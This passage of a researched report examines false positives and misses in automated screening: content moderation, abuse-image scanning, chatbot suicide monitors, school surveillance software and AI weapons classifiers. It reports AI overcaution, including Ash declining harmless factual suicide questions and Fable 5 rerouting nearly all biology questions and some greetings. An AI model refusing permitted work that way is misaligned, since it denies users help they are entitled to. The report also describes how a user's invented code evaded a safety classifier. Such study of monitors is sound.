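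Facebook also shows some posts to fewer people instead of removing them, and it presumably accepts weaker evidence for doing so. Users who complained that it had done this to a post because of suspected suicide or self-injury content won 69% of the time.

Users across all platforms have appealed 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent dispute bodies, which users can turn to next, overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People who appeal probably have better cases than average, so neither share is an estimate of the overall error rate.

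Platforms also make the opposite mistake, failing to remove posts that they should. Euronews (2026) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, one of those dispute bodies, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them.

### Meta's admission and what followed

In January 2025 Meta said that one or two of every ten removals it had made in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of posts a day at the time, and the estimate left out actions against large-scale spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and describes the company's response. Meta switched off its most error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less serious violations,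 it began waiting for a user to report the post before acting.

Meta said these changes halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By August it put the reduction at more than 75% in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean that each removal is more reliable, because Meta was also removing less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the first time. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was still wrong, which is at the better end of the December 2024 estimate. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram.

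According to the same report, Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 posts. Most posts are harmless, so even a specificity above 99.9% leaves a tenth of the removals wrong. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongly removed items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in those three months, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. A software bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

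Raising thresholds should let more bad posts through, and there are some signs that it did. In early 2025, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of what people saw on Facebook, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of such posts in March, and the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. But Social Media Today noted that Meta was taking much less action against bullying and catching less of it before users complained. The measured increases are small, but a company that screens for suicide risk would find it much harder to count the people it missed.

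### Uneven errors across languages and dialects

Meta reverses a much larger share of its automated decisions in some languages than in others. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, the share was 5.9% for Slovenian, 6.0% for Romanian, 10.7% for English, 18.5% for German, 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese. All 24 official EU languages were above the overall 4.1%, probably because the overall figure includes many fake accounts and other items with no language.

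Italian has four times the reversal rate of Romanian, but this may be because Italians appeal more often, not because the software makes more mistakes in Italian. A language with a low reversal rate may also have many mistakes that nobody contested. Measuring precision separately for each language would show whether the software is less accurate in Italian. Only Facebook and Instagram reported such metrics for all 24 languages. X reported them for seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

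Platforms also have fewer moderators to correct the software's errors in smaller languages. A Danish study, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, found that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators, and that TikTok had cut its number from 27 to 11 since 2023.

The evidence on dialects within a language is more direct. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labeled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the tweets. Labelers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in. A crisis classifier could pick up a similar bias if its labelers misread how some groups joke about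 death or describe despair.

### Matching known images and judging new material

False positives matter more in private messages, because the sender chose who would read them. Companies scan these messages mostly for child sexual abuse material, using techniques with very different error rates.

Hash-matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from images that people have already confirmed as abuse. The fingerprint is designed to survive resizing and small edits. The software doesn't have to judge what a picture shows, so it rarely confuses one picture with another. Errors are more likely to come from the list. If someone adds an innocent picture by mistake, the system will flag every copy of it. Meta re-checks entries that produce unusual patterns of actions and appeals.

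Detecting new abuse images is harder than matching known ones, because a classifier has to estimate both whether the person shown is a child and whether the picture is sexual. But a classifier can find ongoing abuse that a list of known images would miss.

Text is even harder to screen. Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, can consist of compliments and questions about school. The same words may be innocent between cousins or two teenagers of the same age, and the software may not know who is writing.

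The European Commission's impact assessment for its 2022 scanning proposal gave developers' own accuracy figures. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, said its image classifier could be set so that 99.9% of its flags were correct, and that at this setting it found 80% of the abuse images in a test set. Microsoft said that about 88% of the conversations its grooming detector flagged were still suspect after review. The 99.9% and 88% figures would probably be lower for ordinary private messages, where abuse is rarer.

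The number of reports that companies make doesn't show how many were false positives. US law requires companies to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports from its apps in the last quarter of 2025, of which over 2 million concerned shared photos and videos and over 660,000 inappropriate interactions with children. A rise in these totals could mean more abuse, better detection or more false positives. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its reports turned out to be correct.

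### What police make of the reports

NCMEC passes reports about users abroad to police in those countries. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 of these reports in 2024 and judged 48% of them not criminally relevant under German law.

That figure is not a machine error rate. Companies report what appears illegal in the United States, and some of it is legal in Germany. Some reports begin with another user's complaint rather than a scan. A classifier can also correctly recognize a nude picture of a child when the picture is a family's beach photograph.

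Irish figures separate these possibilities a little better. NCMEC sent Ireland 4,192 referrals in 2020, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained the figures from the police. Police confirmed 20% as child sexual abuse material and recorded 11% as false positives. Because about 69% fell into neither group, the same data can be used to claim that 80% of the referrals were unconfirmed or that only 11% were wrong.

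Opponents of scanning also often cite a Swiss federal police estimate that about 80% of reports are not criminally relevant. The estimate usually appears without a clear year or definition, so it is weak evidence.

When screening for rare dangers, it would be a good result if half of the flags were correct. A mistake also does more harm than in ordinary moderation, because the police have a file on a named person and an officer may have seen a family's private pictures.

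### The father whom Google reported

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill described in *The New York Times* how a false positive affected a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark. In February 2021 Mark noticed that his toddler's groin was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, so he took some on his phone, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics that cleared up the infection. The phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers.

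Two days after taking the photographs, Mark lost access to his Google account, and with it his email, contacts, photographs and phone number. Google's software had flagged the pictures, and the company had reported him. He appealed and explained the medical reason, but Google refused to restore the account. A San Francisco police investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. The police obtained a warrant for his data, examined everything in the account and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still did not restore it.

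Matching against known images would not have flagged these photographs, because they were new. The classifier was arguably right about what they showed, but they didn't show the nurse's request, which would have cleared him. Google's human reviewers didn't supply that context either, and the company told Hill that they had seen no rash or redness. A second stage of review that looks at the same evidence as the first can miss the same context.

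Hill found a second father in Houston with nearly the same story. Two cases aren't enough to estimate how common such errors are. Few people would want to come forward after an accusation like this, so published cases are probably a small share of the total.

### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

In August 2021, Apple announced a scanning system designed to make false accusations very unlikely. An iPhone would have compared photographs with a list of known child sexual abuse images just before uploading them to Apple's cloud storage. Apple would have learned nothing from a single match. Its staff could have opened the matching pictures only after about 30 matches, and would then have decided whether to report the user to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

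The threshold of 30 matches provided most of the protection against false positives. Suppose the software wrongly matches one innocent photograph in a million. A person with 100,000 photographs then has about a 10% chance of at least one false match. The chance of 30 is negligible if the errors are independent. They might not be if someone took 30 nearly identical shots of the same scene, or if an attacker sent pictures made to trigger the system. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had produced pairs of unrelated images with the same fingerprint.

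Most critics worried less about accuracy than about the system being extended beyond child abuse images, which nothing in the method prevents. A government could demand that Apple add pictures of a banned flag or a protest to the list of images it searches for, and the company would find it harder to refuse once the software was on every phone. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers argued that scanning on the device amounts to bulk interception carried out on everyone's devices.

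Child-protection groups, including NCMEC and Thorn, supported the plan. Their case is strong for known images. Each one records the abuse of a real child, people trade it for years, and a matching system searches the phone only for known images. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down such images, wrote in November 2025 that matching is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. If companies encrypt everything and scan nothing, people can share these images with little risk to themselves.

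Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It kept Communication Safety, a much milder feature that warns children on their own devices about nude pictures they receive or are about to send. The feature does not report anyone to Apple or the police.

Error rates are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the critics object to the "test harm" of searching everyone and to the risk that someone will later change the search's purpose. That risk is greater with chat monitoring, because a company can change what its classifier looks for without users noticing.

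### The EU's rules on scanning messages

The EU has been arguing about the same question since 2022, when the Commission proposed a law that could have forced companies to scan even end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Opponents nicknamed the proposal Chat Control. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

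A temporary EU law allows companies to scan unencrypted messages if they choose, until April 3, 2028. *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected the bill in March 2026 and revived it in July through a rarely used procedure, with an exception for encrypted messages that satisfied neither side.

Negotiators have not agreed on permanent rules. Talks in late September ended without a deal, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* by Breyer (2026), a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against scanning. Negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. As of late November, at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to scan for known images, new images and grooming. Others would exclude grooming, and some would allow scanning only for known images.

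The Parliament wants to replace always-on screening with targeted screening. According to the governments, this would allow searches only of specific users, only with prior approval, and only for known material. The news site netzpolitik says the approval would come from a judge. Searching the narrowest group of people with the most accurate technique should produce far fewer false positives. It would also miss abusers whom nobody suspects, which is the main argument for scanning everyone. France and Hungary insist on including grooming, the category that software has the most trouble telling apart from innocent messages.

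After several years of mass scanning, there is still little evidence on whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, points out that the Commission's own assessment does not clearly establish whether voluntary scanning is proportionate. Supporters reply that legal uncertainty has kept some companies from scanning widely, and Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organizations had found on TikTok. The next negotiating session is scheduled for December 8, 2026.

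## Audits of monitors in chatbots and schools

Social media companies have to publish some figures on their moderation errors, but chatbot makers and school software vendors seldom say how often their monitors are wrong about people in danger. An exception is an audit of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations that users had with Ash in September and December 2025. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

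### Six real cases in 600 conversations

The chatbot Ash has two safeguards. Its developers trained it to suggest crisis services in response to signs of suicide or self-harm. A separate safety classifier screens the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. To check both safeguards, the researchers had a separate AI judge classify each conversation four times by whether it contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

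The judge could also be wrong, so clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labeled them. They found six real cases. The judge, which needed three votes out of four to flag a conversation, flagged 11 conversations, including all six real cases. Its specificity was therefore 99.2%, and 55% of its flags were correct.

A flag from this judge multiplies the odds of a real case by about 119, somewhat more than the 90 assumed in the earlier example of a chatbot screen. The assumed accuracy therefore seems achievable, at least for software that assesses each finished conversation four times. The judge caught all six real cases, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. At 54%, a flag would multiply the odds by only 64.

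More than half the flags were correct partly because risk was fairly common, as expected on a mental health app. About 1% of the sampled conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the same judge screened a million users of a general chatbot, of whom 0.15% were in danger, it would flag all 1,500 of them and about 8,400 others, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. That share could be anywhere from 7% to 33% given the margin of error on the specificity alone.

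The sample included only people who had agreed to share their conversations for research, so it may also differ from Ash's other users. People who distrust the company are less likely to have agreed, and they may hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them.

### What a stricter threshold changed

In September, the researchers sent a conversation to psychologists if the judge had flagged it in even one of its four votes and the safety classifier had not caught it. This produced more false positives than the psychologists could keep reviewing, so in December the researchers required three votes.

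| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged, out of 10,000 | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| No suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 231 (84%) | 33 (49%) |
| Real cases | 45 | 35 |

Psychologists read about six conversations for each real case in September and about two in December. In December they read 86% fewer false positives and found only 22% fewer real cases.

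The samples come from different months, so changes in the users or the classifier may explain part of the difference. The judge stayed the same, and 258 of the September conversations had at least three votes, close to the 224 in December. This suggests that the stricter threshold accounts for most of the drop in flags.

It is harder to tell what the stricter threshold missed. In September, 318 conversations had only one or two votes, and every user at risk in them received crisis resources. But some of the 45 real cases may have been among those conversations, and no psychologist would have read them under the December rule.

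Slingshot AI's psychologists were checking the classifier's results afterward. If they had been deciding whom to contact that day, reviewing 276 conversations, 231 of them harmless, would have delayed help for the users in the other 45. The audit is a small real-world example of why a company's threshold depends on how many conversations its reviewers can handle, as well as on the relative harm of false alarms and missed cases.

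### The cases that the classifier missed

Across both months, psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the safety classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot had suggested crisis services on its own, usually the 988 line. In the other three, the user had talked about self-harm and received no crisis resources in that conversation.

One of those three had used the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of a conversation. Another had promised the chatbot that they would contact a person, and the chatbot recommended 988 two conversations later. The third had wanted to cut themselves that morning and later wrote that the urge went away after they talked to Ash. This user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues made the stricter choice and counted all three as failures, although the third user seems to have got what they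 needed.

One user invented a code in which shapes stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colors showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they never mentioned suicide or self-harm. The chatbot could use the user's earlier explanation of the code, and it gave crisis resources.

The audit reports error rates for the judge but not for the classifier that users encounter, though the classifier's sensitivity can be roughly estimated. Psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught 85% of the 536 real cases that the judge flagged. But the random sample suggests that there were fewer real cases. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations were real cases, the total was about 200, and the classifier missed 80 of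 them and caught only 60%. The random sample contained just six cases, so the total could be as high as 430, which would put the classifier's sensitivity at about 81%.

The chatbot itself gave crisis resources to most of the at-risk users the classifier missed. If it does as well on the cases the classifier catches, about 96% of users at risk would have received crisis resources without separate screening, and the classifier's banner adds only the remaining few percent. A separate classifier could still be worth running as a backup, especially for chatbots whose own replies are less reliable than Ash's. The audit measured whether users saw crisis resources, not whether they used them or were safer afterward.

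Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three failures among the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. This slightly understates the rate, because psychologists found no risk in at least 264 of the 800. Dividing the three failures by the estimated 200 to 536 conversations with real risk gives 0.6% to 1.5%, which is still low.

They also calculate from the random sample that Ash fails to give needed crisis resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That limit is low largely because about 99% of conversations contain no real case, so even a chatbot that never gave anyone crisis resources would fail in only about 1%. Ash failed none of the six users who needed help, but six users are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 46%. The 77 out of 80 result is much better evidence that failures are uncommon.

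Caution can make a chatbot less useful to people who are not at risk. In a separate test with the classifier switched off, the researchers put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and six general-purpose models, 100 times each. When asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, Ash answered directly 7% of the time, compared with 100% for all three versions of GPT-5. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time and the other models 74–100% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rates could reflect indiscriminate avoidance and not only good judgment about risk. A student writing an essay on suicide prevention would presumably find Ash unhelpful.

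### Indirect signs in simulated teenage chats

People who use a mental health app expect to discuss their mental health, but a teenager using a general chatbot may only hint at it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 chatbots respond to such hints. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which used 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions in which the teenager said more or less about the problem, accepted or declined help, or argued when the chatbot set a limit. One AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations, and another scored the replies.

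The researchers ran every scenario with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first. The instruction reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the rate stayed at 52% for indirect signs of suicide risk and close to 75% for self-harm.

Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it, so a chatbot that responded well to three versions and badly to a fourth still failed. These rates therefore do not mean that chatbots missed half of all hints. The failure rate for a single conversation must be lower, unless a chatbot that fails one version fails them all.

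Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they generated before replying, which gives some indication of where the failures arise. At the start of a conversation, the chatbots treated a warning sign as a safety concern in this reasoning 69% of the time, mentioned it without connecting it to any risk 30% of the time, and left it out 1% of the time. After the teenager had fully disclosed the problem, they treated it as a safety concern 89% of the time. The models had usually processed the relevant words but had not interpreted them as a clinician would.

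Replies often failed even when the chatbot's reasoning recognized the risk. The failure rate was 66% when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan every step the clinicians' criteria required, and 14% when it planned every step. Some of the planned omissions were responses to the teenager's wishes. In one case, the chatbot's reasoning was that the user had already declined counseling, so it should not press the point immediately. This counts as a failure under the criteria, but a teenager may stop talking to a chatbot that repeats the same suggestion after every refusal.

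Clinicians mostly found the simulated teenagers realistic, but no real teenagers took part or judged whether they were believable. The AI model that scored the replies agreed only moderately well with clinicians on whether a reply was adequate. The test also accessed the models through developer APIs, without the separate classifiers and human reviewers behind consumer apps, so the 52% is not the false-negative rate of any company's screening. It does suggest that current models have trouble with indirect signs, and a screening classifier has to interpret the same ambiguous words.

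Ash responded to all six real cases in the audit's random sample, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with SAFE-Teen because the two studies used different kinds of cases. In the audit, clinicians counted a conversation as a real case only if they recognized the risk from the text, so the audit would not count a miss if the hints were too faint for them to notice. In SAFE-Teen, the clinicians who wrote the scenario knew from the start that the teenager was at risk.

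### Monitoring software in schools

Thousands of US school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to check what students write on school accounts and devices. The vendors do not publish their false alert rates, so the public can learn them only where a school has kept its own records.

One such district is Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of records the news agency had requested. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

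If the officials were right, slightly more than a third of the alerts were correct. That is a good result for a screen for something rare, and three times the 12% in the earlier example. But the officials judged whether an alert was worth following up, which is a much looser standard than a clinician's finding of suicidal thoughts. The alerts also covered nudity and other matters besides suicide and violence, so the figure doesn't measure how well the software finds students in danger.

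Alerts that are correct a third of the time are probably accurate enough to justify a quiet talk with a counselor. They would justify a police visit only if a needed visit did at least twice as much good as a needless one did harm.

In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged photographs by students in a photography class as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' online storage before anyone had checked. The principal's office called the students in, and some proved the mistake with copies saved on their own devices. A student without a copy would have lost the work and the evidence of the mistake. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Another student, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

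Torkzaban and other current and former students sued Lawrence Public Schools in 2025, arguing that the monitoring was unconstitutional. Students also allege that the system blocked an email requesting records, according to the AI Incident Database's *Lawrence Public Schools (USD 497)*. Gaggle reportedly denies compromising privacy.

School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those students would otherwise have died, many people would accept several hundred false alarms a year. Anne Costello, a school board member, described it as a trade for the greater good. But the count of threats comes from the district that bought the software, and it doesn't show how many of the students would have come to a teacher's attention anyway.

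False alarms can reach a large share of students. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation of Gaggle in Vancouver, Washington, found that the software had issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, around 10% of the district's enrollment. If each year's alerts fell on students independently, about a third of them would trigger one during four years of high school, but the same students probably trigger alerts repeatedly, which would lower that share. At the district's arts school, about one student in four triggered an alert, perhaps partly because the school assigns a lot of creative writing. One girl there had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

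A false alarm can still be useful. Chele Pierce, a counselor in the same district, said that alerts let her build relationships with students she might not otherwise have met. This resembles the argument that teenagers who get false positives in medical screening may benefit from the attention. The argument is strongest when a counselor responds to the alert.

In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Of these, 72, or about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalization under the state's Baker Act. The law allows authorities to hold a person for an examination, so the total does not show how many of the students the examiners then considered dangerous to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember an involuntary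 examination as traumatic and damaging.

The Polk figure is not directly comparable with the one from Lawrence, a much smaller district with far more alerts per year, because the officers in Polk may have received only the more serious alerts.

The most severe response in the Associated Press report was to a joke by a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. In August 2023, her friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote in a chat on her school account that "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

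The software correctly identified words about killing people, but the surrounding messages would have shown a human reader that she was joking. A Tennessee law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. In effect, schools could no longer start with a milder response, and there was little chance for someone to read the rest of the chat before reporting it.

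Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software for its intended purpose, which is to find early warning signs and intervene before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, said that its product helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". Schools and legislators do choose the response, but a vendor that knows some of its customers must call the police has a reason to demand stronger evidence before it sends those customers an alert about violence.

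Lurye reports that educators say such software has saved lives. They may well remember a student whom an alert helped, but they may never learn of one who was in danger and triggered no alert.

### Screening all traffic for weapons risks

Anthropic has published more precise error rates for a different kind of screen, which checks all user requests to its Claude models for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions of this screen.

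| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |

The second version needs less computation because it runs in two stages. First, a very simple classifier called a probe checks every exchange. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations Claude has already made while processing the conversation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, according to the United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. The second classifier needs more computation and reads the user's request and Claude's reply together. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to refuse.

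Out of a million harmless exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. The second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags. The probe's many false positives are tolerable because a flag alone doesn't affect the user. Running a more compute-intensive classifier on every exchange would have increased compute use by 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the system, reports that the final design reduced the compute needed for that approach by a factor of 40.

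Anthropic found in testing that the probe and the more compute-intensive classifier complemented each other, as two stages need to. This is probably because the probe uses Claude's internal calculations, while the classifier uses the text.

The improvement is large for frequent Claude users. If errors were independent, a person who made 300 harmless requests would have had a 68% chance of at least one needless refusal with the first version, compared with 14% with the second.

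These are Anthropic's own measurements, and the two columns are not perfectly comparable. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that the first version caused. The 0.05% comes from one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 1% cost is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, most refusals will be wrong if real attempts are rare enough. If one exchange in 100,000 were a serious attempt to build a weapon and the system caught every one, it would also refuse 50 harmless requests for each real attempt, so only 2% of refusals would be correct. That may be acceptable for refusals, because a needless one wastes a few minutes of a user's time while a missed attempt could kill many people, but 2% would be far too low to justify calling the police.

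At this computing cost, money is probably no longer much of an obstacle to screening every conversation. A company could probably build a similar two-stage system for suicide risk at a similar price. Matching the original system's error rate would be harder, because experts can specify which laboratory methods are dangerous more easily than which sad messages indicate a risk of suicide.

### Rerouted requests

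Anthropic's newer and more capable models have much broader safeguards, and the 0.05% figure does not apply to them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable Claude model answers flagged requests instead, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but it did not say what share of the triggers were mistakes. If nearly all were, the false-positive rate per session could have been close to 5%. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported complaints about refusals of harmless messages, in one case apparently a greeting. It said Anthropic had not immediately responded when asked to quantify them.

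Many of the biology errors were deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic and did not want to delay the release for a more precise classifier. People who asked Fable 5 to interpret their lab results got an answer from the weaker model. In August 2026, an update that allowed more everyday health and educational questions cut rerouting in biology by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

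Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions in September, and reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic has not published the starting points for these reductions, so they do not show how many harmless requests the classifiers still reroute. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* names the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026 but does not give the rates. In those categories, which include biology, Anthropic charges for a request even if the classifier blocks it before Claude has written anything, so some users pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

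Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the topics it means to block, which include virology, toxicology and drug design. Under this definition, rerouting a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus counts as correct, even though the researcher is no threat to anyone. Anthropic could therefore eliminate every false positive, as it defines them, and still turn away most professional biologists. To address this, it offers a form of targeted exemption that lets researchers apply for access with looser safeguards.

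The classifiers check files, search results and saved memories as well as what the user types, so a document that someone else wrote can trigger them. Errors can also persist, because after a switch the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

Rerouting is a mild response, but it has put off some customers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. The newest version, Fable 5.2, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

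### Guessing users' ages

Age prediction applies always-on screening to users instead of conversations. Many companies want to give minors extra protection, but as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, underage users can often misstate their age. OpenAI therefore estimates it. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the system uses the general topics a person discusses, how and at what time of day they use ChatGPT, and the age of the account. Users it classifies as minors may get a version that is more careful about violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and dieting.

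OpenAI acknowledges that the system can make mistakes, but TechRepublic's report includes no error rate. False flags should make up a smaller share of the total than in screening for suicide or violence, because teenagers are not rare. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the software recognizes 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. Two thirds of the accounts it restricts would then belong to teenagers and one third to adults, perhaps including teachers who often discuss homework.

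Mistakes are more serious when a platform uses age to decide who may have an account. TechRepublic notes that Meta recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia that it believed belonged to children under 16. If 5% of those decisions were wrong, more than 37,000 people lost their accounts by mistake.

The opposite error, mistaking a teenager for an adult, leaves the teenager with the adult version. SAFE-Teen gives some idea of what that teenager would lose, because it tested chatbots with an added instruction based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. With the instruction, the rate at which chatbots encouraged emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and the rate at which they failed to keep romantic and sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. When a teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed just as often after being told the user's age.

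## Experiments and natural experiments on withheld disclosure

Audits of monitors can't measure how many people keep quiet because they expect software to flag their words or a stranger to read them. Legal scholars call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech, searches or disclosures because they expect someone to watch or report them.

To learn whether expecting to be monitored changes what people say, and whether it silences the people a screen is supposed to find, researchers have to compare people who expect monitoring with similar people who don't. Some researchers assign people to the two groups at random. Others use a natural experiment, in which an outside event, such as a leak or a new law, changes what people expect.

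### How silence can cancel better detection

Suppose that 1,500 of a million chatbot users are in danger and that all of them write about it. A classifier with 80% sensitivity finds 1,200 of them. The company then raises the sensitivity to 90% and announces that staff will read flagged conversations. If all 1,500 still write about the danger, the classifier will find 1,350. But if 167 of them, or one in nine, keep quiet because of the announcement, it will find 1,200 of the remaining 1,333, the same number as before.

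The share of people in danger whose silence cancels an improvement is

$$1 - \frac{\text{old sensitivity}}{\text{new sensitivity}}$$

The better the old screen, the smaller the loss of disclosures that tends to cancel the gain from a more sensitive one. If sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%, losing about 5% of disclosures is enough.

People who keep quiet also lose whatever help the chatbot itself would have given. Ash may already suggest crisis services to 96% of the people who disclose that they are in danger. If adding a classifier to such a chatbot, even a perfect one, led more than 4% of these people to keep quiet, fewer of them would see crisis resources than without it.

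If monitoring leads a person planning an attack to stop asking a chatbot for advice, the monitor can no longer detect the plan, but the attack may be harder to carry out without that advice. Someone who stops writing about suicide because of monitoring gets no comparable protection.

### Promises of confidentiality

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes a randomized trial with 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of an office visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor.

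Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The share willing to seek future care was 67% with a promise and 53% without one.

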